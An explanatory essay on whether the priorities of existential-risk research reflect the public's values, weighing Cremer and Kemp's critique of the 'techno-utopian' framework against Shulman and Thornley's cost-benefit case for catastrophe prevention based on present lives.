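# Whether existential risk priorities reflect the public's values

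## What existential risk prioritisation is and where values enter it

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will go extinct or will permanently and drastically lose its potential. Examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Existential risk researchers, who study these dangers or work to reduce them, have to judge which is gravest, what would lower it, and whether money would do more good there than in, say, treating malaria. They need estimates of fact, such as how likely a nuclear war is, and judgements of value, such as how much it matters whether people who do not yet exist ever get to live. Few people do the ranking, though the dangers threaten everyone, and critics have asked whether the rankings reflect the public's values.

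### What the definitions cover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present sense. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, specified that the extinction must be "premature" and that the potential at stake is potential "for desirable future development". The first change allows for the fact, which Greaves (2023) spells out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. The second change puts a value word, "desirable", into the definition.

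Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Greaves regards his definition and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys potential too. She also explains that researchers want a concept wider than extinction because other outcomes could be about as bad. For example, a nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level permanently, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world forever.

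Those examples are grim on almost any view, but the definitions also cover less obvious cases. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique from inside the field, points out that Bostrom's scheme would count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity lived peacefully and fairly for a billion years but never made another major technological advance. His texts support this. In 2002 he listed "crunches", in which human life continues but never develops into a society of technologically enhanced beings, and one of the causes he gave was a stable social order that stops technological progress. In 2013 he called the same thing "plateauing", a form of permanent stagnation in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which he defined as close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. He judged the failures other than extinction to be comparable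 to it in seriousness.

The answer is less clear under Ord's definition. Civilisation survives in the peaceful world and life there is not terrible, so on a plain reading it fits none of his three kinds of existential catastrophe. But if humanity's potential includes settling other star systems, spending a billion peaceful years on Earth would forfeit most of it.

Bostrom describes extinction and stagnation as classes that he specifies by purely descriptive criteria, and this is true as far as it goes. One can check whether a society has stopped inventing things without holding any moral view. To put the stoppage on a list of catastrophes, though, one needs a reason to think it a great loss, and the reason he gives is that mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives. (He adds that a catastrophe in his sense need not be bad all things considered,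 only that it usually will be.)

Greaves reaches a similar point by asking what "potential" could mean. She concludes that it comes down to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If potential instead meant the best future still open to humanity, a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling would destroy none, because the best future would still be open, even though the definition should cover just this sort of event. If she is right, nobody can say how much potential an event destroys without first saying how valuable different futures are.

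### Who does the research and who pays for it

Existential risk researchers do not all share the same values, so any claim about "the field's values" has to specify whose they are. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field to the last two decades and describe three waves. The earliest work was shaped by transhumanists, who think it worth using technology to change human beings, even into new kinds of being. After 2009 the field grew through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and who brought an ethical concern for the very long-term future. More recent researchers draw on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and are less interested in ethics. The waves overlap, and many scholars have moved between them.

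Oxford was long the centre of this research. Its Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, closed in 2024 after almost two decades, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute ran from 2018 to 2025. Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and other researchers work in non-profit organisations, many of them around San Francisco.

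Private donors supply much of the money. CSER says on its *Support us* page that none of its work would be possible without them. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cremer and Kemp counted its grants up to December 2021 as $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, though not all of the AI money concerned existential risk. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety alone at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. The next largest funder on its list, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025.

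### The argument for priority, input by input

Bostrom argues for spending on existential risks ahead of others by multiplying a probability by how much is at stake. Some of the inputs are factual and others are value judgements, so a reader who disagrees with the result may be disputing either kind.

The probability of catastrophe is a factual input, though an uncertain one. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, but he acknowledges that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. How much a given measure would lower the probability is also a factual question, and it may be harder to answer because nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error.

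The number of lives at stake is another factual input. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each, or 10¹⁸ years of life. He assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. The estimate rises to at least 10³⁴ years of life if people settle other parts of the universe, and to 10⁵⁴ years if future minds run on computers.

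What those lives are worth is a question of value. Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists already or will exist only if we act in a certain way. He does not defend these assumptions against rival theories, and says that one could relax them. They are close to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so that adding happy people is good. Greaves observes that such a view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad. It is less clear what follows from "person-affecting" views. Roughly, an outcome is bad on these views only if it is bad for someone, and a person who never exists is not around to be worse off.

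How much weight to give suffering is a separate value judgement. Someone who thinks preventing misery matters far more than creating happiness may agree with Bostrom about how many people a long future would contain, but doubt that such a future would be good on balance. Greaves also notes that some people would welcome early extinction because of what humans do to other species. That position combines a factual claim about the harm with a judgement about how much animals matter.

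Acting on a tiny probability because the stake is enormous is a normative choice. A person could accept every number and still refuse to let a one-in-a-million chance direct the budget. The product of probability and stake also does not settle how much impersonal concern for humankind should count against present needs, such as relief from hunger and disease, or against duties to one's own family or fellow citizens. Bostrom's critics sometimes overlook that he proposes maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb for people acting from impersonal concern, and that he says there are clearly other moral ends.

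The table shows how much the expected benefit of reducing extinction risk depends on evaluative inputs. For a hypothetical measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it multiplies that reduction by the number of lives at stake under four sets of assumptions. Bostrom's own illustration uses a reduction a hundred times smaller, one millionth of one percentage point.

| Assumption | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
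|---|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people now living count | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future lives count fully, and Earth stays inhabited for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
| As in the row above, but each future life counts one millionth as much as a present one | 18 billion, after weighting | 18,000 |
| Future lives count fully, but humanity goes on facing a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction every century | about 10¹² | about 1 million |

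If only the living count, a health programme of the same cost that is certain to save 100,000 people is better than the measure against extinction by a factor of about twelve. If all 10¹⁶ future lives count fully, the measure against extinction is better by a factor of 100,000. The third row shows that, on Bostrom's figure, future people dominate the sum unless each future life counts for less than about a millionth of a present one. The last row keeps the same values but forecasts that a humanity which escapes one danger will go on to meet others, which reduces the result ten-thousandfold.

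Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are lives on Earth, at a smaller population than today's, so the peaceful world without new technology could in principle contain all of them. That world is a catastrophe only for someone who gives great weight to the further lives that would take place in space or on computers, or to the much longer and better lives that technology might allow. So a person can agree that extinction would be a disaster for future generations without believing that stagnation would be one too.

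### Three kinds of gap

If researchers and the public would choose differently between the two programmes, they have a priority gap, meaning a difference in what they would fund or do first. This gap can have two sources.

A value gap is a difference in what two groups think is good, bad or owed, with the facts held fixed. If both sides accept that the measure cuts the risk by one in a million and that 10¹⁶ people could follow us, but one side counts only the living and so still prefers the health programme, they differ in values. A belief gap is a difference in what two groups think is true. Two people with the same moral views, who both count only the living, can disagree about funding the measure because one thinks it cuts the risk by one in a million and the other thinks it cuts it by one in ten thousand. The second person expects it to save 800,000 lives, eight times as many as the health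 programme, so she funds it.

The same arithmetic can also lead people with different values to the same priorities. The second person in that example would fund the same project as a researcher who counts all future generations but believes in the smaller effect. A poll that asked only about funding would find that they agree. Agreement or disagreement about priorities is therefore weak evidence about values unless the study also establishes what respondents believe about the facts.

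### Three senses of "unrepresentative"

The complaint that existential risk researchers are unrepresentative can also mean several things. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist, using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group that holds decision-making power and that random selection from the population would be unlikely to produce. Part of the complaint is demographic. Researchers may differ from the public in age, sex, education, wealth or nationality, and the main centres are in a few elite universities and one wealthy part of California. Another part is about values, as Cremer and Kemp object that the field's dominant moral assumptions are not those of most people alive. They also object, on grounds of accountability, that a small group backed by wealthy donors has growing influence over policies that affect everybody.

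Each of these can be true without the others. A field that recruited evenly from every country might still attract only people who care unusually strongly about the far future. Researchers whose values matched the public's exactly could still depend on three or four donors for their salaries. The remedies also differ. Wider recruitment would do little about accountability, and a public vote on funding would not change researchers' own values. The dispute is mainly about values, but accountability affects how much any gap between researchers' values and the public's would matter.

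There are three main views. Cremer and Kemp hold that the field's leading framework, which they call the techno-utopian approach, rests on moral positions that few people share, and that it is risky to use such a framework to decide which dangers count and what to do about them. Defenders of the priorities reply that ordinary concern for living people and their descendants is enough to justify a large effort to prevent extinction. Bostrom thought it plausible that most of the world's population would favour such policies after reasonable deliberation. A third view is that a research field need not share the public's values, so a proven value gap would not by itself show that researchers are studying the wrong things.

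## The case that the field's values are unrepresentative

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER when they released *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They call the academic study of human extinction commendable and overdue. In the forum post announcing the paper, they added that they agree with some parts of transhumanism, utilitarianism and longtermism. They object to the field's reliance on a framework that combines all three.

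### The argument premise by premise

Cremer and Kemp begin by arguing that the field's founding texts, Bostrom's early papers and the popular books that followed them, draw on three doctrines. Transhumanism supplies the idea that enhanced or artificial beings could live far longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarianism adds that more such lives are better, wherever and whenever they take place. Strong longtermism is the view that, in many important choices, the best option is the one with the best expected effects on the far future, which makes the other two ideas a guide to action now. Together, the three doctrines imply that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that people today have an overwhelming duty to prevent this, by exceptional measures if necessary.

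The three doctrines fit together well, but nobody has to accept them all. A transhumanist may want a longer life for herself and have no opinion on how many people should exist in a million years. A total utilitarian may think the far future is too hard to influence. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that people with other moral views have reasons to fear extinction, such as duties to future generations. But they deny that these reasons lead to strong longtermism and call the non-utilitarian case for it weak so far.

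Their next premise is that accepting all three doctrines is probably a fringe position. Arithmetic supports this, because the share of people who accept all three cannot exceed the share who accept the least popular one. If 20 per cent of the public accepted each doctrine, and accepting one made people no more or less likely to accept the others, fewer than 1 per cent would accept all three.

The remaining premises are that the framework affects which dangers researchers name and which remedies they propose, and that both concern everyone alive. Cremer and Kemp conclude that tying the subject to the values of a small and powerful minority is undemocratic. They also expect wider participation to improve the work, citing research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argue that diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones. They think voters would block the most extreme proposals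 because they would be among the casualties.

They call the reliance risky because of moral uncertainty. Nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so a field that relies on one of them exposes everybody to the consequences if it is wrong. Philosophers have proposed hedging, by giving each theory a weight that reflects one's confidence in it and adding up the results. Cremer and Kemp object that total utilitarianism tends to win such sums once the future population is large. Suppose a person is 99.9 per cent confident that only the 8 billion people now living count, and gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the view that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count as well. After weighting, the future lives come to 10 trillion, more than a thousand times the present population. (The sum assumes that one can compare value across moral theories, which is itself in dispute.)

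Cremer and Kemp concede that a view's unpopularity is no evidence that it is false, but they claim that relying exclusively on one unpopular view is dangerous. Replying that total utilitarianism is a respectable position would therefore not be enough, though one could still reply that a research field has no duty to share the public's values.

### How the framework affects risks and remedies

The field's values most clearly affect its choice of risks when a disaster falls short of extinction. If only the living count, extinction would be about 1.1 times as bad as a disaster that killed nine in ten people but from which humanity fully recovered. It would be more than a million times as bad if 10¹⁶ future lives also count, and money spent on the lesser disaster would then look close to wasted. Bostrom contrasted efficient philanthropy with "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and Cremer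 and Kemp think that on his view much work on recoverable catastrophes would plausibly count as such projects. They recognise that Ord is more moderate. He thinks some spending on such catastrophes is justified because they could make an existential one more likely.

Cremer and Kemp also complain that the field often puts speculative dangers such as AI ahead of climate change, for which there are far more data. Differences in values explain less of this, since a researcher may rank AI first simply because she thinks it is more likely to kill everyone, which would be a difference in belief. The same applies to another of their main objections, that the field studies hazards one at a time and neglects how a moderate shock could spread through a fragile society. If they are right, this would be a mistake even if the whole public were total utilitarians.

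Values have more influence on remedies. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019, is that some future invention might devastate civilisation unless governments had far greater powers to prevent it. One safeguard he describes is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that every citizen would wear, so that officers could watch for dangerous activity and send drones or police. Cremer and Kemp call this his preferred solution, although the passages they quote describe only what certain scenarios would require.

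The obvious alternative to constant surveillance is to stop developing the dangerous technology. Bostrom considered this hardly realistic and so harmful that it would be a catastrophe "in its own right". People with any values might accept the first reason, which is about feasibility, but the second is much easier to accept for someone who already regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Someone who did not might prefer a world that had given up some inventions to one under constant surveillance. Cremer and Kemp see the same reluctance to stop technology in the field's support for building advanced AI safely over delaying it.

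Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do with such arguments. They point out that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person, the president, the power to launch a nuclear attack. They do not think that most believers in the techno-utopian approach want authoritarian measures, only that a threat to an astronomically valuable future could seem to justify almost anything. The nuclear example supports a broader worry. Americans feared nuclear war because it would kill them, so a warning about extinction could help to concentrate power whatever values lay behind it. Cremer and Kemp accept that every approach to existential risk carries some of this danger, but argue that the techno-utopian approach carries more.

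### Ord's "potential"

Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means the whole set of futures open to humanity. The definition mentions neither technology nor happiness, so it looks compatible with any idea of a good future. He proposes that people first reduce existential risk to a very low level and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that although the definition is neutral in the abstract, the way it is used is not.

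A researcher listing existential risks has to decide which losses belong on the list before the Long Reflection is finished. She might call a stable society with strict limits on technology a dystopia, while its members thought it a good place to live. Keeping all options open, as Ord could suggest, would not spare her this decision, because some options, such as a permanent dictatorship, are not worth keeping, and protecting one good future can mean closing off another. Greaves' conclusion that potential comes down to expected value leads to the same difficulty. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would agree on some cases, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter.

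They also claim that the values Ord supplies in practice are techno-utopian. They observe that the last chapter of *The precipice* discusses transhumanist expansion into space at length and with admiration, and that Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. He also describes "desired dystopias", in which people come to want something that ruins their prospects, and one of his examples is a society that completely renounces technological progress.

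Agriculture is a weak example for the claim, since many people with no interest in transhumanism would dread losing farming and industry forever. One reader objected under Cremer and Kemp's post that 48.6 per cent of infants and children would die in a future without industry. The reader gave no source for the figure, but the objection relies only on the ordinary belief that it is terrible when children die.

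Renouncing technology is a better example for them. Ord argues that if humanity stopped developing technology, natural hazards would eventually destroy it. Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology and better-directed resources would fail to keep people safe, and they cite a best guess that natural hazards have at most a 0.05 per cent chance of causing human extinction per century. At a constant 0.05 per cent, humanity would survive for another 200,000 years on average. Ord is therefore probably right over millions of years, unless people find ways to deflect asteroids and survive huge volcanic eruptions. But whether renunciation would be a catastrophe for that reason depends on how much one cares about people who might live after the first 200,000 years, and a strong longtermist may well disagree with most other people about that.

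Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition to Ord's in one respect. Bostrom states his commitments openly, so readers can see what they would have to reject.

### Evidence that few people share these values

Cremer and Kemp had little direct evidence for their claim that the three doctrines are rare. They cited a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. They inferred that fewer philosophers are utilitarians and fewer still are total utilitarians.

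The inference is sound if total utilitarianism is a theory of right action, which is how Cremer and Kemp define it. But Bostrom's argument needs only the weaker assumption that an outcome with more happy lives in it is better. A philosopher can accept this and still think it wrong to kill one person to save five, in which case she would not call herself a consequentialist and would not be among the 23.6 per cent who do. Cremer and Kemp also say that philosophers have not reached a consensus on moral theory, so a field that adopted any one theory would probably fail to represent them. And philosophers, who spend their time on moral theory, may answer quite differently from everyone else.

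Cremer and Kemp's evidence on transhumanism is a 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members. Of the 760 respondents, 90 per cent were male, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey shows what sort of person joined the association, but not how many people outside it would like to slow ageing or improve their memory. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept some or all transhumanist premises.

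For the rest of their case, they rely on what most people would probably find unintuitive, such as the claim that extinction and a peaceful billion years without major inventions are both existential catastrophes. They mention early experiments on how people judge extinction and the creation of new lives, in which answers varied with context and wording, and ask for many more. Beard and Torres are blunter about the earliest wave of research. If the field's aim is to subjugate nature, explore posthuman life and create something like 10⁴⁶ people, they write, most people will probably find it absurd. They offer no survey either, and though their guess is plausible for these aims together, stated in those terms, it is little evidence of how people would react to any one of them.

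### Evidence that researchers hold them

Showing a gap between the public's values and the field's also requires knowing what existential risk researchers think. Cremer and Kemp inferred the field's values from its best-known texts rather than from a survey of researchers, on the grounds that these texts supply the standard definitions and reach the largest audience.

Cremer and Kemp support this with citation counts. By May 2021, Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper by Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues, one of the few to propose a different framework, had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it favors Bostrom, whose papers had been available for much longer. Adjusted for the number of papers and their years in print, his lead shrinks from about 44 to 1 to about 5 to 1. That is still good evidence that researchers who want a definition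 of existential risk go to Bostrom for it. But scholars also cite works they reject, as *Democratising Risk* itself does.

Cremer and Kemp also cite the field's funding, including $10 million from Elon Musk to start the Future of Life Institute and two sums from Open Philanthropy: more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute and $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. They add that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has published essays that strongly echo the techno-utopian approach. So an influential person at the field's largest funder found these ideas appealing, but it is harder to infer what the recipients believed, as some of the money went to the institute where Cremer worked.

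Money could also affect what researchers are willing to publish. Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that they might lose their funding if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. Grantmakers for Open Philanthropy and EA Funds replied under the post that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and one from EA Funds expressed interest in paying for more of it. Beard and Torres also suspected that some critics had censored themselves. If so, that would strengthen the complaint about donors' influence, but it would also make researchers' texts a less reliable guide to their values, because the literature would look more uniform than their actual views.

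### Whether the description fits the field

Some of the more than twenty people who reviewed drafts of the paper told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate. But one critic who thought the paper poorly argued still found its description of the approach accurate. In the paper, Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that picks out the essential features of something that varies in reality. They point out that people can talk sensibly about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ.

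This is a fair defence of the concept, but it limits what they can do with it. A researcher who rejects transhumanism is no counterexample to an ideal type, but the ideal type also cannot establish that researchers hold all three doctrines. The arithmetic that makes the combination rare among the public applies to researchers too. If 60 per cent of researchers accepted each doctrine, the share who accepted all three could range from zero to 60 per cent, depending on how far the groups overlapped.

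Beard and Torres, whose history of the field runs to 2020, describe considerable variation. The table shows how their three waves of research relate to the three doctrines.

| Wave | Transhumanism | Total utilitarianism | Priority for the far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from 2002 | Central | Central | Implied by the goal of reaching technological maturity |
| Second, after 2009, through effective altruism | No prior commitment | Common, though not required | Central |
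| Third, in recent years | Not a shared aim | Many uncommitted, some opposed | Less attention than to present dangers |

The definition of existential catastrophe also changed in the second wave. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining it as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which removed Bostrom's reference to technological maturity. Effective altruists also chose causes by how neglected and tractable they were, as well as how important. Beard and Torres explain that many effective altruists put AI first for those reasons, and not necessarily because they thought it was the most likely cause of a global catastrophe. Such a priority depends partly on facts about where other people already spend their money.

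The third wave includes people who reject the founding values outright. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher whom Beard and Torres discuss, holds that a catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings". On her view, extinction is not vastly more important than lesser disasters, and slow problems such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity deserve much more attention.

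Beard and Torres count themselves in this third wave, so they have a stake in its importance. They judged that by 2020 effective altruist longtermism and the study of interacting global systems were the field's two dominant paradigms, and that they were in many ways incompatible. This seems to conflict with Cremer and Kemp's statement that the field still has no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an alternative. Third-wave researchers have produced several ways of classifying risks, but no shared rival definition of existential risk. Beard and Torres also estimated that a large portion of the field's scholars, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions. If so, one of the three doctrines, or something close to it, was common among researchers in 2020. Beard and Torres cite no count,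 so the estimate seems to be an informed impression.

Newer evidence comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, a review that Kemp co-wrote. They collected all 3,437 documents in a large open database that mention existential risk or global catastrophic risk, the broader category of disasters that kill a significant fraction of humanity or do comparable harm. They then grouped the documents by shared references and excluded those that used the terms in an unrelated sense. Annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Before 2010, foundational texts and work on governance made up most of the literature. Research has since spread more evenly over ten clusters, which include AI, climate change, pandemics and, from 2015, food security.

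The field's range of topics has widened, as its defenders maintain. It is less certain that its range of values has widened too, because researchers may work on crop failure either to protect the long-term future or to keep millions of people from starving. In fact, Jehn and colleagues report that the foundational texts directly inspired the food security cluster.

They also found that Bostrom's 2002 paper, a 2008 collection he edited with Milan Ćirković, and *The precipice* remain the most prominent works. As research spread to new disciplines, most of it continued to refer to the foundational texts, probably for definitions. This is stronger evidence for Cremer and Kemp's claim that a founding framework still guides the field than for any claim about what individual researchers believe.

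Even so, the common definition may have become less demanding. Jehn and colleagues define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of catastrophes "judged to be of a similar magnitude", and their examples are a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship. They do not mention technological stagnation. Someone still has to judge which catastrophes are of similar magnitude, but a person could use this definition without holding any transhumanist views, and Kemp is a co-author of the paper.

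Some of the critics' more recent work restates their argument, and some is collaborative. In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp say that the techno-utopian approach "currently" dominates the field, though the chapter's citation counts still date from May 2021. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) brings together research on the systemic sources of global risk and research on worst-case outcomes. Its twelve authors include Kemp and Anders Sandberg, who has argued elsewhere that humanity could begin to settle the universe in the foreseeable future. The paper shows that people on different sides of this argument can work on the same problems, though a single paper cannot show how common such partnerships are.

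The field's membership has changed less than its subject matter. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute about 60 per cent of publications, that about three quarters of authors are men, and that none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Beard and Torres expect greater diversity to change the field's ethics, citing a reanalysis of 40 studies in which men preferred utilitarian judgements more strongly than women did when these conflicted with moral rules. However, this difference is an average for people in general, and the women who choose to study existential risk may have moral views as unusual as those of the men who do.

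## The case that ordinary values support the same priorities

Some defenders of the field's priorities accept that few people are total utilitarians, but argue that nobody has to be one to share them, since a catastrophe that ended humanity would also kill the people now alive. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, complained that effective altruists often introduce the danger of AI by asking whether descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. He thought it more persuasive to tell anyone under about 50 that AI might kill them and everyone they know. Most projects against pandemics and nuclear war also aim at disasters that could happen within 10 to 30 years, and Alexander believed that concern for the distant future rarely changes what a thoughtful person would fund.

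In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) turn this idea into a calculation for the US government. They argue that it should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Both have worked in the field, Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley at the Global Priorities Institute.

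### The calculation

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on safer roads or cleaner air. Economists estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, by asking them or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average the reduction would save one of them. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

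Shulman and Thornley apply the method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They take the risks over the next century mainly from Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

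They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in five steps.

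1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
2. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
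5. The government would pay at the start of the decade, but Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit comes only at the end. They discount it by 7 per cent a year, the highest rate in official guidance, which leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. Around 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, about $517 billion, still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious inputs. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and combining it with the $11.8 million figure and a 3 per cent discount rate raises the benefit to $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

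### If the risk is lower

The 0.1-point reduction has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley support it with a thought experiment. They find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the worlds that fit the present evidence. That share depends on how often a catastrophe would happen without the programme. On their risk estimate, the cautious version removes about 5 per cent of the risk and the preferred version about 27 per cent. The table keeps those proportions fixed and lowers the risk estimate.

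| Risk of global catastrophe this decade | Benefit, cautious inputs | Benefit divided by cost | Benefit, preferred inputs | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | $646 billion | 1.6 | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
| 0.185% (ten times lower) | $65 billion | 0.16 | $805 billion | 2 |
| 0.0185% (a hundred times lower) | $6.5 billion | 0.016 | $80 billion | 0.2 |

With cautious inputs, the programme is not worth its cost if the risk is below about 1.1 per cent per decade. With the preferred inputs, it is still worth its cost at a tenth of the assumed risk, but at a hundredth it would not be worth $400 billion even if it removed the danger completely.

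People who accept every value judgement in the calculation can easily disagree by a factor of ten about the risk. No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also treat all of Ord's 10 per cent as a risk of mass death, although his definition of existential catastrophe includes dystopias in which most people might live. For nuclear war, they rely on models in which smoke from burning cities ruins harvests for years, and some scientists doubt that the effect would be so severe.

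The pandemic measures, which make up about 94 per cent of the programme's itemised costs, have firmer support. The case for them doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, since pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century. That frequency suggests an annual risk of 1 per cent. One estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the annual risk to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. This is only slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures would cost, but the $16 trillion estimate was based on 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total is now over 1.2 million.

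There is no comparable record for AI, but the AI measures are cheap, at up to $10 billion for the decade. Even with the cautious inputs, they would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. Someone who thought the danger from AI was a hundred times smaller than Ord does could still support the measures if she expected them to remove about 15 per cent of it. If only present lives are counted, the case for AI safety research therefore depends less on the risk estimate than the case for the whole programme does, though it still requires some confidence that the research works.

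### What citizens would accept

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for preferring cost-benefit analysis. If a government believed that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, it would have reason to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and keep it because most citizens would withdraw their support.

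Shulman and Thornley propose that governments instead fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, and no others. They claim that this would lower existential risk by almost as much as the extreme policy, because the most effective measures pass the test and later ones have less risk left to remove. For example, if two measures would each halve a 1 per cent risk, the first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. Diminishing returns are therefore plausible, but Shulman and Thornley do not measure how quickly returns diminish, so "almost as much" is their judgement.

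Shulman and Thornley see persuading the public as the remaining role for longtermists. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments as well as to protect themselves. The US Department of Justice once counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If longtermists convinced Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not lobby, even in private, for more than the public is willing to pay for. They argue that longtermists owe respect to their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a public that feared sacrifices for the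 future might reject the whole cause.

Ord disputes that longtermism leads to extreme demands. A person can value future people equally and still think there are limits to what a government may force anyone to give up for them, just as people who value foreigners equally need not support unlimited foreign aid. His own proposal in *The precipice* is modest. He would multiply world spending on existential risk by at least 100, and perhaps eventually raise it to 1 per cent of world output. This is a fair defence of longtermists, but a finance ministry cannot work out from a limit on sacrifice how large a reduction in risk to demand for each billion dollars, as it can from cost-benefit analysis.

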